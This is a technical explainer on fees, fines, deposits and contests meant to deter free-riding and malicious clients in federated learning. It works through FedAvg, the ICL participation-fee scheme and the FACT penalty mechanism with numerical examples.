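# Fees and penalties against free-riding and malicious clients in federated learning

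## Why clients free-ride or sabotage, and what a price can change

Federated learning lets many parties, called clients, train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A client can be a phone, a hospital or a company. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a server, which combines the results into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones, whose photographs and typed text make good training data but are often too private to upload. Hospitals and banks have since adopted it to learn from one another's records without handing them over.

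Federated learning relies on work that the server cannot watch. A client may skip the training and still receive the model, or it may send a harmful update. Some researchers propose to address both problems with fees for joining, payments that depend on the result, fines, charges for downloading the model, and deposits. The effect of these measures depends on what a client gains by misbehaving, which depends on how the training runs.

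### One round of training

Training goes in rounds. In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), the server begins a round by picking some of the clients at random and sending them the current model. Each of these clients makes a set number of passes over its own data, nudging the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) in whatever direction lowers its error. It returns the adjusted model. The server then takes a weighted average of the models it has received:

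w(t+1) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ(t+1)

Here wₖ(t+1) is the model that client k sends back in round t, nₖ is the number of samples client k holds, and n is the total number of samples held by all clients in the average. If three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 samples, their models get weights of 10, 30 and 60 percent.

The server does not verify the nₖ that each client reports. In this example, a client that holds 100 samples and reports 900 raises its share from a tenth to a half. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) uses an unweighted average because a server can hardly check the counts. The server cannot directly check the training either, because it receives the parameters but not the data.

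Clients receive the new model at the end of each round, regardless of what they sent. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, ran a typical set-up with 50 clients. Only five trained in each round, but all 50 received the updated model.

### Free-riders and malicious clients

A free-rider is a client that wants the shared model while contributing little or nothing. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) introduced the term to this field and gave two main motives: the client may have no data it can use, perhaps because of privacy worries, or it may want to save computing power. It still has to send something, but it can send random numbers or return the model it has just received. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) showed that a client can get the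 final model without ever changing its parameters, although a server can catch this crude version with simple checks. Free-riders slow training for the other clients. If a client with a tenth of the weight returns the old model, the average moves only nine tenths as far as the remaining clients would have taken it. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) notes that training usually still converges with free-riders present, but the model suffers and the burden falls on the honest clients.

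The effect of a price depends on why a client free-rides. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, separates free-riders that lack data or computing power from "selfish" ones that have both and hold them back. A fine can push a selfish client into training, but a client without data can only pay or leave. Nakamura also lists reasons why an organization that starts honestly might later stop: a smaller computing budget, new priorities, or a partner that has become a competitor.

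A malicious client wants the shared model to fail. In label flipping, the attack that Tolpegin and colleagues study, the client might relabel its airplane pictures as birds and then train exactly as instructed. The finished model becomes more likely to mistake airplanes for birds. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or the training software. A cruder attack is to send random parameters. Malicious clients can also falsify whatever they report about themselves, as *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

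The literature does not consistently distinguish free-riders from malicious clients. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), for instance, also uses "free rider" for a client that tries to derail the training. The overlap is understandable, because a lazy client and a hostile one can both send random parameters, and the server receives the same thing in either case. But their aims differ, and the effect of a price depends on the client's aim.

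A free-rider is trying to save money or effort. If a company saves 10 by not training but is fined 15 for it, the company does better by training. A malicious client gains from something else, such as a rival's broken product or the damage itself, and the server doesn't know how much that gain is worth. Wang, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Incentivized Collaborative Learning*, argue that the same pricing deters both, since no adversary would dare to join and risk an excessively high cost. That holds for an attacker that pays its own fines and values the money above the damage. Tolpegin and colleagues describe how an attacker can get malicious clients into a federation by adding its own devices, taking over honest ones, or bribing their owners. If the attacker has hijacked a hospital's machine, the hospital pays the fine. If it has bribed the owner, it can add the expected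 fine to the bribe. Fines still make sabotage more expensive, but no particular amount is sure to stop it. Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024), in *FACT or Fiction*, set the problem aside by assuming that clients are selfish, not malicious.

### Why supplying nothing can be the best choice

Bornstein and colleagues describe a selfish client by a loss that it tries to make as small as possible. The loss has two parts, the error of the model the client ends up with and the cost of the data it uses. A client training alone on m samples has the loss

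A/m + cm

The constant A represents how hard the model is to train and grows with the noise in the training steps. The first term shrinks as m grows because more samples average out more of the noise. The cost per sample, c, covers collecting and processing it. Both terms are in the same unit, which can be treated as money.

The client should add samples until the next one raises its data cost by as much as it lowers its error term. Setting the slope of the loss, −A/m² + c, to zero gives m = √(A/c). With A = 1000 and c = 0.1, the client uses 100 samples, and its loss is 20, the sum of an error term of 10 and a data cost of 10.

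Now let the client join a federation in which the others supply S samples. The model learns from everybody's data, but the client pays only for its own:

A/(m + S) + cm

The same calculation gives m = √(A/c) − S, or zero if that is negative. Each sample from someone else replaces one the client would have bought.

| Samples from the others (S) | Client's best choice (m) | Error term | Data cost | Loss |
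|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 400 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

If the others supply 400 samples, the client's first sample would lower its error by about 0.006 and cost 0.1. Supplying the 100 samples it would have used alone would lower the error from 2.5 to 2 and cost 10. Its total loss would then be 12, compared with 20 if it trained alone and 2.5 if it contributed nothing.

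Suppose that five such clients each begin by supplying 100 samples. Each has a loss of 12 and can cut it to 2.5 by stopping while the others continue. But if all five stop, there is no model, and each would do better to start supplying data again. The clients settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where no client can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In this example, that happens whenever they supply 100 samples in total, the same amount one client would have used alone, whether each supplies 20 or one supplies all 100.

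In the even split, each client has an error term of 10 and a data cost of 2, so its loss is 12, the same as when every client supplied 100 samples. Going back to 100 each would cut the model's error to a fifth but leave each client's loss unchanged. The five clients would do best at about 45 samples each, with a loss of about 8.9. A server that sets prices therefore has to choose between the best model and the best outcome for the clients, because the two require different amounts of data.

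*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) proves that when clients' costs differ, only the client with the lowest cost supplies any data, and it supplies only what it would have collected alone. In the numbers above, a client with c = 0.4 would use 50 samples by itself, so it has no reason to add any once the lowest-cost client has contributed 100. The paper gives the example of a government that orders makers of self-driving cars to share driving data. Each maker then collects less, and all of them end up with about as much data as before. If a task's cost is too high for any one client to attempt it alone, standard federated learning does not make it feasible, because nobody will make the first contribution.

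These results assume that all clients draw on the same kind of data, but *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023) gives examples in which free-riding arises from differences in the clients' data as well as from differences in cost. The assumption that clients weigh costs and benefits is harder to defend. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) observes that it suits organizations better than phone owners, because next-word prediction trains automatically inside an app and leaves the user little to decide.

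Even among organizations the calculation is a prediction, and people who run real projects mostly handle the problem in other ways. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning between organizations. All of them worked within established relationships under legal contracts, which set out what each side must supply and the penalties for breach. Clients worried that those with the least data gain the most, and federations tended to form among organizations of similar size. Neither clients nor software providers were actively considering published incentive schemes. Pricing schemes therefore matter most for federations that do not yet exist, among strangers or partners of very different sizes, where a contract and a shared history cannot solve the problem.

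### What a price has to respect

A client joins only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by staying out. Economists call this participation condition individual rationality. In the example, a client that stays out has a loss of 20. A client that supplies 100 samples alongside 400 from the others has a loss of 12, so it will accept a fee of at most 8. Plain FedAvg always meets the condition in this model, because a client gets the others' data for free and can only gain from it.

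Truthfulness means that no client can gain by misreporting, whatever the other clients do. The server does not know the clients' costs c and may have to ask for them. Suppose the server expects each client to supply the number of samples that would be best for that client alone. A client with a true cost of 0.1 can then claim 0.4, and the server will expect 50 samples from it instead of 100. The client's loss falls from 12 to about 7.2, and it breaks no rule that the server can check.

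Budget balance means that the money the server collects covers the money it pays out. For example, a fine of 12 from one free-rider funds a reward of 3 for each of four contributors. But if the fine deters all free-riding, nobody pays it and the rewards have no funding. Wang and colleagues consider a stricter version, in which all fees and rewards add up to exactly zero, so the server makes no profit or loss.

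### Where a price can act

The simplest price is a flat entry fee, which does little by itself to reduce free-riding. A fee of 5 raises a contributor's loss from 12 to 17 and a free-rider's from 2.5 to 7.5, so supplying nothing is still better by 9.5. A fee between 8 and 17.5 makes matters worse, because it drives out clients that insist on supplying their 100 samples while free-riders stay.

A payment can change what a client does after joining only if it depends on what the client does. One option is a fine for supplying less data than agreed. If the other clients supply 400 samples, any fine above 9.5 makes supplying the full 100 the better choice, and the client still prefers joining to training alone. Another option is a participation fee that the server sets after the round, based on how well the joint model and the client's own model performed. This fee can be negative, which makes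 it a reward. A client that already has the finished model has little reason to pay a fine, so the server can collect a deposit beforehand and return it to clients that keep to the terms.

Incentives can also be non-monetary. Karimireddy and colleagues rule out payments as an added complication and instead have the server return a less accurate model to clients that supply less.

With a download charge, clients pay for the model itself, and the server can use the income to buy updates. Suppose it charges each client 10 for the model and pays 0.1 per sample, up to 100 samples. A client that uses 100 samples gets its 10 back and has a loss of 12, compared with 12.5 for a client that contributes nothing. With five full contributors, the server collects 50 and pays out 50. But the payment depends on a sample count that the client reports. A free-rider that reports 100 samples and uses none also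 gets its 10 back, so its loss is 2.5 again.

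## Participation fees tied to the collaboration's result

A download charge that refunds clients per sample fails when clients lie about their sample counts. Incentivized Collaborative Learning (ICL) avoids this problem by basing fees on something the server measures itself. After each round, the server tests the models on its own data and calculates every client's fee from the results. Wang and colleagues proposed the scheme in 2023, and Wang, Le and colleagues (2024), in *ICL*, published a shorter version with the same algorithm and fee formula.

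### Four stages

At the start of a round, the server announces a price plan. The plan is a formula because the amounts depend on results that do not exist yet. Each client reads the plan and decides whether to join. Those that join, called participants, commit to paying at the end of the round.

The server then chooses some participants as the round's active clients, and the rest are idle. The active clients train on their own data as in FedAvg, the server averages their models, and every participant receives the new model. Finally, the server measures the quality of the new model and of each active client's own model, enters the results into the formula, and charges every participant.

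Wang and colleagues give the example of clinics that hold data on different patients. Every clinic that joins gets the model and owes a fee, whether or not it has to train. The price plan should set a low fee for a clinic that trains and does well, a medium fee for one that doesn't train, and a high fee for one that trains and does badly.

### What the clients and the server want

Let z be the collaboration gain, meaning how good the joint model is after the round, and let zₘ be the gain of the model that client m sent back. A function U converts a gain into money. If client m joins, its profit is

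profitₘ = U(z) − U(zₘ) − feeₘ

A client that stays out has a profit of zero, so the participation condition is that its expected profit from joining is at least zero. The condition uses expected profit because the client doesn't know beforehand whether it will be active or how well the round will go. In the experiments, U leaves the gain unchanged, so a gain of 0.1 is worth 0.1 in money to every client and to the server. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real value depends on what its owner can do with it, and suggest that U could differ between clients.

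U(zₘ) only roughly represents what the client would have had without the others. An honest client starts training from the last joint model, so its own model already contains other clients' work. A malicious client that sends random parameters has a terrible zₘ, but it would be unlikely to use that model itself. The formula still assigns it a large benefit from joining. More generally, the worse a client's own model is, the more it appears to gain from the joint one, so the fee has to rise faster than the benefit as quality falls.

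The server wants to maximize the expected value of

λ · (sum of all fees) + U(z)

The weight λ sets how much the server values money relative to the model. At λ = 0, the server cares only about the model. The strict form of budget balance, in which fees add up to zero, suits this case because the server has no use for the income. At λ = 1, the server values fees and the model equally. If λ is very large, the server mainly wants the fees, but the model still has to be good enough for clients to pay for it. The experiments use λ = 0.1.

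Fees only move money between the clients and the server, so they cancel out when everyone's profits are added and λ is 1. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for n participants, maximizing the average profit of the server and the participants is the same as maximizing the server's objective with λ replaced by (λ − 1)/(n + 1). The proof treats the clients' own gains as constant, which holds only for a fixed set of participants, but in practice the price plan affects who participates.

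### Who joins at equilibrium

The server is a player in ICL too, so a Nash equilibrium also requires that it does not want a different set of participants. Wang and colleagues express the equilibrium as two conditions. Both must hold for every client that joins, and both must fail for every client that stays out:

E[U(z) − U(zₘ) − feeₘ] ≥ 0

E[λ · feeₘ + U(z) − U(z without m)] ≥ 0

The first is the participation condition. In the second, "z without m" is the gain the collaboration would have had if client m had not joined, so the last two terms measure the client's effect on the joint model. A client that improves the model passes even if it pays nothing, while one that damages the model passes only if its fee, weighted by λ, makes up for the damage.

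The two conditions together determine how much damage the server will tolerate. If the client's benefit from the joint model is B and the damage it does is h, the client accepts any expected fee up to B, and the server wants the client at any expected fee of at least h/λ. Some fee is therefore acceptable to both whenever h is at most λB. With λ = 0.1, a client that expects a benefit of 0.20 can lower the joint gain by up to 0.02, and the server will still prefer to include it and collect the fee. With λ = 0, the server wants to exclude a client that does any damage. A server that uses ICL to protect its model should therefore choose a small λ.

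The theorem has little predictive value by itself because its proof treats one client at a time, with the others' decisions fixed, and does not show that any price plan meets the conditions for all clients at once.

### Why the clients need to know the rule beforehand

The server in ICL sets the price plan so that unwanted clients expect to lose money by joining. These clients choose to stay out, and the server never rejects a client. The remaining clients then produce a better model.

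Wang and colleagues contrast this with pricing after the collaboration, where the server trains the model first and then divides money according to what each client contributed. A common basis for the division is the Shapley value, which is a client's average improvement to the joint model over all the orders in which the clients could have joined. If the clients learn about the division only after training, it cannot affect who took part, and any harmful updates are already in the model.

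ICL also calculates its charges after the round, so the difference is when clients learn the rule. A Shapley rule also changes what clients do if the server announces it in advance. In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) analyze a rule that pays each client its Shapley value minus what the joint model is worth to that client. Clients who know this rule when they decide how much data to supply will supply more than would be best for the group, because the Shapley value also includes the improvement a client would make to small groups with little data, where each sample is worth more.

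The choice of formula determines which clients stay away. Alkarmi and colleagues compare each client's result with the best it could do by training alone. When the clients' data are dissimilar, the Shapley rule can leave a client worse off than training alone, even if its data helps the others. They also simulate a client whose data can harm three others. If the others' data harms this client too, the Shapley rule compensates it, and it stays even though it does mild damage. If the client benefits from the others' data, the rule charges it, and it leaves even when its own data is slightly helpful.

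A second rule in the same paper refunds each client's data costs and charges it for the value it gets from the joint data. Under some technical assumptions, this rule leaves a client worse off than it would be alone exactly when its data harms the others on balance. ICL is meant to provide this kind of screening too, but it only requires a yes or no from each client, while this rule requires every client to propose contributions and prices for all the others.

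Screening works only if clients have a fair idea of how good they are. Wang and colleagues consider an overconfident client that joins when it should not. If the server chooses it to train, the client pays a penalty and learns from the experience. Otherwise, it pays the idle fee and does no harm. The first bad update still enters the model because the algorithm averages the active clients' models before it tests them one by one. ICL relies on the price alone, although a server with test data could leave a poor model out of the average.

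### The fee in the experiments

The general framework allows many price plans. In the federated learning experiments, an idle client pays a base fee F, and an active client pays

F + F · (−1 + γ · S(z − zₘ − θ₂))

The base fee is F = θ₁ · z, so θ₁ is the price per unit of collaboration gain. The −1 cancels the base fee for active clients, which leaves them with γ · F · S. The penalty multiplier γ is a constant that Wang and colleagues set by hand to 11, 101 or 2001. S is a smooth switch with a value between 0 and 1:

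S(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v/s))

The input v is the amount by which the client's shortfall, z − zₘ, exceeds a cut-off θ₂. S is close to 0 when the shortfall is well below the cut-off and close to 1 when it is well above. The client's fee therefore rises from almost nothing to nearly γF, and is half of γF at the cut-off. The constant s sets how sharply the fee rises, and the experiments use 0.005.

Suppose that a round lowers the test loss (the model's error on the server's test data) by 0.20, so z = 0.20. Let θ₁ = 0.5, θ₂ = 0.15 and γ = 11. The base fee is 0.10. If 100 clients have joined and ten of them trained, the bills might include these:

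| Client | Own gain zₘ | Shortfall | S | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | not measured | none | none | 0.10 |
| Active and honest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Active, just inside the cut-off | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Active, at the cut-off | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Active, just outside the cut-off | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Active free-rider that returned the old model | 0.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
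| Active, sent random parameters | −1.50 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Near the cut-off, a small difference in test results changes the fee sharply, with a more than sevenfold rise between a shortfall of 0.14 and one of 0.16. Further from the cut-off, the fee hardly changes. The client that sent random parameters pays the same fee as the free-rider, although it does far more damage.

The honest client in this example barely meets the participation condition. It has a 90 percent chance of being idle and paying 0.10, and otherwise pays almost nothing, so it expects to pay 0.09 for a benefit of 0.10. If its own model were better, its benefit would be smaller and it would not participate.

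The 90 idle clients pay 9.00 in total, and nobody receives any of it. As long as F is positive, the lowest possible fee is zero, so a good client can avoid paying but cannot earn a reward. Fees also weigh heavily in the server's objective, which adds up the fees of all participants but counts the model once. Even with λ = 0.1, fees of 9.00 contribute 0.90, against 0.20 for the model.

The same framework also allows a plan that does balance. Wang and colleagues describe one for assisted learning, a related method in which organizations help each other without sharing their models. One client does the work, and each of the others pays that client a share c of the gain. The share must be small enough that the other clients prefer paying to doing the work themselves. If there are five clients, and the best one would produce a gain of 0.20 and any of the others only 0.10, the largest share that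 meets this condition is one sixth. Each idle client then pays 0.033 and the active client receives 0.133. With a larger share, the weaker clients would also prefer to do the work.

### How the server sets the cut-off and the price

The right cut-off changes as training goes on. In the example, a free-rider that returns the old model falls short by 0.20. Late in training, a round may lower the loss by only 0.01, so the same free-rider would fall short by only that much and pay nothing with a cut-off of 0.15.

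The server therefore resets θ₂ in each round with Jenks natural breaks, a method from mapmaking that groups nearby numbers together. Given shortfalls of 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.20, it would put 0.20 in its own group. The method finds groups in any list of different numbers, so it can put some honest clients in the worse group even when nobody is cheating.

After that, the server adjusts θ₁ and θ₂ by gradient ascent, which moves them a small step in the direction that raises an objective. It has to announce its prices before training, so it cannot use the results of the current round. It relies on the last joint gain and, for each client, on the measurements from the last round in which that client was active. For each client it calculates

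S(Bₘ − feeₘ) · (λ · feeₘ − hₘ)

and it adds up the results. Here Bₘ is the client's estimated benefit from joining, hₘ is the estimated damage, and feeₘ is the expected fee. If an active client's chance of selection is ρ, the expected fee is F · (1 + ρ · (−1 + γS)), with S evaluated at the client's last recorded shortfall. In the experiments ρ is 0.1.

The first factor predicts whether the client will join. It is close to 1 if the client expects a profit and close to 0 if it expects a loss. Wang and colleagues use the smooth switch again here because gradient ascent cannot optimize through a yes-or-no decision. The second factor is what the server gains if the client joins.

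The server estimates the damage using the client's weight in the average, the difference between the joint model and the client's model, and how moving the average away from that client affects test performance. The estimate relies on a theorem for large federations, where the average hardly depends on which participants the server happens to choose.

Suppose a client's expected fee is 0.20 and its estimated damage is 0.05. The second factor is then 0.1 × 0.20 − 0.05 = −0.03. The server does better if this client leaves, so the client pushes the prices up. A harmless client that is certain to stay also pushes them up, since a higher fee means more income, but only until it comes close to leaving.

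The simulated clients join if Bₘ − feeₘ is above zero, which is the same rule the server uses to predict whether they will join. Malicious clients follow it too, so the experiments assume that they weigh the fee against the benefit as other clients do. The client in the table that sent random parameters has an apparent benefit of 1.70 and an expected fee of 0.20 at γ = 11, so it joins again.

The algorithm doesn't specify a starting record for a client that has never been active. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, about 35 still have no record after ten rounds. Records also go out of date. If a client was last active in round 5, its record looks poor in round 50 simply because the joint model has improved since then.

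### Why the server picks some clients at random

In the general framework, the server may choose active clients based on the model quality that participants report. A free-rider can exploit this by reporting that its model will be poor. The server then doesn't select the free-rider or test its model, and the free-rider pays the idle fee and gets the joint model.

Wang and colleagues address this by giving every participant a minimum chance of selection, whatever it reports, so that selection works as a random inspection. A free-rider gains nothing on average by joining if its chance of selection, multiplied by the fee it would owe when selected, is at least its benefit from the joint model.

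In the example, the free-rider gains 0.20 from the round. If it could be sure of staying idle, it would pay 0.10 and keep half of the gain. With a one-in-ten chance of selection, it pays 0.10 nine times out of ten and 1.10 the tenth time, for an average of 0.20, which equals its gain. If inspections are rarer, the penalty has to be larger to have the same effect.

The opposite lie, in which a poor client claims to be excellent, is less useful because the client is then more likely to be active, and the server tests active clients' models.

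The server also loses little by selecting clients at random if their reports contain little information. Wang and colleagues prove that random selection does almost as well as the best possible selection in a simple case where the noise in the clients' models is much larger than the differences between the clients. In the federated learning experiments, the server selects all active clients at random, so reports have no effect.

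A server could instead test every client before training starts. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) first shows what happens if the server only asks clients how good their data is. The server requests fewer samples from clients with better data, because they gain less from joining and would otherwise leave. Every client then claims to have the best data, which is the opposite of the free-rider's lie in ICL. Clients with good data do better alone and drop out, which lowers the average data quality among those who remain. In the end, either nobody takes part or only the client with the worst data does.

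Capitaine and colleagues solve this without money. Every client that joins gives the server a small number of samples, and the server uses them to estimate the quality of the client's data and decide how much more to ask for. With high probability, this makes full participation an equilibrium. Unlike ICL, this method checks everyone before any bad data can affect the model. But the server sees raw samples, which federated learning is meant to avoid, and a malicious client could hand over good samples and send a harmful update later, whereas ICL tests the update itself.

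### Whether the base fee is positive

In the example bills, the gain is the fall in test loss since the previous round. Wang and colleagues define it that way when they describe the algorithm, but when they describe the experiments they use the negative test loss, so a loss of 0.80 is a gain of −0.80. A higher number is better under both definitions, and a client's shortfall within a round is the same because the previous round's loss cancels out.

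The base fee differs because it equals θ₁ · z, and z is always negative under the second definition. Unless θ₁ is also negative, an idle client receives money and a poor active client receives γ times as much. The following table shows the fees for a previous loss of 1.00 and γ = 11, in one round where the loss falls to 0.80 and in another where an attack raises it to 1.10.

| Definition of the gain | θ₁ | Idle client, loss 0.80 | Poor active client, loss 0.80 | Idle client, loss 1.10 | Poor active client, loss 1.10 |
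|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in test loss | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| Negative test loss | 0.5 | −0.40 | −4.40 | −0.55 | −6.05 |
| Negative test loss | −0.5 | 0.40 | 4.40 | 0.55 | 6.05 |

The rule in the second row is backwards because the worst clients earn the most. The first row's rule works as long as the model keeps improving. If malicious clients make the model worse than in the previous round, the gain turns negative and the server pays them. The third row's rule always penalizes clients that contribute poorly, but participants pay more for a worse model. For example, an idle client pays 0.40 when the loss is 0.80 and 0.10 when the loss is 0.20.

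The text does not show which version the experiments used. The 2023 paper lists the learning rate, momentum and other settings for the price update, but not the sign or starting value of θ₁. The 2024 text also omits the sign and starting value, and it repeats both definitions of the gain. It does correct a different mistake in the zero-sum plan, where the 2023 text at one point has the payment fall, rather than rise, as the gain rises.

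Several details support the third row. The algorithm calculates a gain for the initial model, which has no previous round to compare with, so the negative test loss fits better. The price update raises the fees of clients that are sure to stay, which under the second definition means pushing θ₁ below zero, though the time this takes depends on the missing starting value. In the results, larger values of γ mostly helped against clients that sent random parameters, whereas with a positive θ₁ a larger γ would have increased those clients' payment for joining.

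Even the third row has a problem of scale, because the formula for the negative test loss sums the losses on all 10,000 test images instead of averaging them. An average loss of 0.80 would then give a gain of −8,000, and with s = 0.005 the smooth cut-off would become a sudden jump. Averaging the loss would fit the chosen s much better. Anyone reproducing the scheme has to decide both the sign of θ₁ and the scale of the loss before charging any fees.

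## Penalties for contributing less data than agreed

ICL charges clients according to how their models perform on the server's test data. In Penalized Federated Learning, by Bornstein and colleagues, each client instead agrees to use a certain number of training samples and pays a fine that depends on how many it actually uses. Clients can get around the fine by lying about their costs, so the full scheme, FACT (Federated Agent Cost Truthfulness), adds a fee and a contest.

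The agreed number of samples is the number the client would use if it trained alone, m* = √(A/c), which is 100 in the running example. The other clients again supply S = 400 samples. In the theory, A is half the product of the training step size, the noise in those steps, and a bound on how fast the slope of the model's error can change.

### How the fine changes the best choice

Without a fine, a client that supplies 100 samples can save money by cutting back. Dropping one sample saves 0.1 in data costs and raises the client's error term by A/(m* + S)², which is 0.004. The net saving, g, is 0.096. To keep the client at 100 samples, the fine has to rise by the same 0.096 when the client drops a sample. Bornstein and colleagues use a fine with this property:

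fine(m) = λ · (g/(2λ) + m* − m)²

The constant λ sets how harsh the fine is, and the server calculates it separately for each client. It has no connection with the λ in ICL. The fine is a parabola whose slope at m* is exactly −g, so it cancels the client's saving there. The client's total loss curves upwards everywhere, which makes m* its only best choice. With λ = 0.000576, the numbers are:

| Client's samples (m) | Error term | Data cost | Fine | Loss |
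|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 19.36 | 21.86 |
| 50 | 2.22 | 5 | 10.24 | 17.46 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 10 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 150 | 1.82 | 15 | 0.64 | 17.46 |
| 200 | 1.67 | 20 | 0.16 | 21.83 |

A free-rider now has a loss of 21.86, which is worse than the loss of 20 it would have if it trained alone. The server calculates g from the amount the others supply, so supplying 100 samples stays the best choice whatever that amount is.

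The table also shows that a client is fined 4 even if it supplies the agreed amount of data. The fine reaches zero only at about 183 samples and then rises again, so a client that supplies far too much is also fined.

### Why a harsher fine is better for honest clients

The fine for a client that keeps to the agreement is g²/(4λ). This has to be no more than the client's benefit from joining, or it will train alone. The benefit, B, is the fall in the error term:

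B = A/m* − A/(m* + S) = A·S/(m*(m* + S))

In the example it is 10 − 2 = 8. Bornstein and colleagues therefore set

λ = g² / (2(2 − α)B)

where the server picks α from 0 up to, but not including, 2. An honest client then pays (1 − α/2)·B and keeps the rest of the benefit. The table above uses α = 1, so the client pays 4 and keeps 4. At α = 0 it pays the whole 8 and gains nothing by joining.

At α = 1.9, λ is ten times as large as in the table. The fine for supplying nothing rises from 19.36 to 67.60, but the fine for supplying 100 samples falls from 4 to 0.40. The fine at 100 samples falls because every version of the fine must have the same slope there, and a steeper parabola has that slope closer to its bottom, where the fine is smaller.

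Penalized Federated Learning has no rule for returning the fines to clients. If five clients each supply 100 samples under the fine with α = 1, each has a loss of 16, compared with 12 when they free-ride on each other and supply 20 samples each. The fine produces a better model by making each client supply more than the 45 or so samples that would be best for the group.

### A fee equal to the whole benefit

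The agreed amount of data depends on the cost each client reports, so a client can still benefit by exaggerating its cost. At α = 1.9, a client that reports a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.1 cuts its loss from 12.4 to 8.1 by supplying only 50 samples.

To prevent this, FACT charges a contract fee before training, in addition to the fine. The contract fee is the client's benefit from collaborating minus the fine. The two charges therefore always add up to the benefit,

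A·S/(m(m + S))

where m is the number of samples the client uses. For 100 samples the total is 8. If α is 1, this consists of a fine of 4 and a contract fee of 4.

Adding this total to the client's error term and data cost gives A/m + cm, the loss of a client that trains alone. The other clients' data no longer affects this loss, so the client has no reason to use less data than it would alone. A client that uses 50 samples pays 17.78 and has a loss of 25, the same as if it had trained on them alone. The fee grows without limit as m approaches zero, which shuts out clients with no data.

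The client also gains nothing from joining at this point, because its loss is 20 with or without the federation. Any net benefit must come from a reward the server pays later.

The total no longer includes the fine or the reported cost. A client that claims a cost of 0.4 therefore pays the same as one that tells the truth, provided both use 100 samples. The fee alone stops clients from cutting back on data, even if they lie about their costs. The money must still be returned in a way that doesn't give them a new reason to cut back or lie.

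### The contest that returns the money

After training, the server randomly divides the reported costs into groups of three. The client with the median cost in each group wins, and the server breaks ties at random. The winner receives about three times the average contract fee of the other clients, because the two losers in its group receive nothing.

If every client pays a contract fee of 4, the winner gets a little under 12. Its loss falls from 20 to about 8, while the losers stay at 20. The average loss is about 16, as under the fine alone. The server never pays out more than it collected in contract fees, and it keeps the fines. A larger α moves more of the money into the contest, but it is still a lottery in which two out of three clients have the same loss as they would without the federation.

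A client can influence its chance of winning only through the cost it reports. Let F be the share of clients whose costs are below that figure. To win, the client needs one rival below it and one above it, which can happen in two ways, so its chance is

2F(1 − F)

This reaches its maximum of one half when F is one half, so the best report is the median cost. Bornstein and colleagues assume that clients know nothing about each other's costs, so each considers its own cost equally likely to be above or below anyone else's. The client's own cost is then its best guess at the median. If it exaggerates its cost, it expects to be the highest in its group too often, and if it understates its cost, the lowest too often.

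The argument fails once clients know something about each other's costs. Suppose the true costs in a group are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.15. The client with a cost of 0.15 loses if it is honest, but if it knows the other two costs, it can report 0.09 and win. Even a rough idea of the others' costs helps. A client whose cost is higher than that of 90 percent of the others has an 18 percent chance of winning if it is honest and a 50 percent chance if it reports the median.

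Doshi, Kesari and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too*, and Bornstein and colleagues both describe FACT as a scheme in which honesty is best whatever other clients do. The proof shows only that honesty is best for a client that believes its own cost is typical. A client that lies by reporting the median to win more often still pays the same fee and still does best by using 100 samples, so the lie takes some reward from honest clients but does not reduce the data used to train the model.

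### What the experiments tested

Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers with 16 clients on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each client used 3,125 photographs or 3,750 digits, and the researchers set the cost per sample so that a client training alone would use the same number. They tested one split in which clients had similar data and two in which clients had different mixes of classes.

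The researchers simulated the contest in 100,000 trials, varying how far each client's reported cost was from its true cost. Honest reports gave the largest gain in every setting. But the rivals' costs were drawn from a bell curve centered on the client's own true cost, so every client was treated as having the median cost. The proof makes the same assumption, so the simulation was almost certain to agree with it. The assumption also overstates the reward, because an honest client wins half the time in the simulation, while only one client in three can win in a real group.

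Compared with training alone, FACT reduced the average client's loss by up to a factor of three on CIFAR-10 and four on MNIST. FedAvg reduced it further when every client contributed in full, because the clients then kept the whole benefit. Bornstein and colleagues treat that result as a limit that selfish clients would never reach. They did not compare FACT with other incentive schemes because, they argue, no earlier scheme had the same properties.

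The theory cannot explain reductions this large. When a client trains alone on its best amount of data, its data costs equal its losses from error (10 each in the running example). Even a perfect joint model would only halve the total, because the client would still have to pay for the data. In the experiments, however, 3,125 photographs cost a client only about 0.0003 in total, so the reductions probably come from the joint model's lower test error, which other federated methods would also provide.

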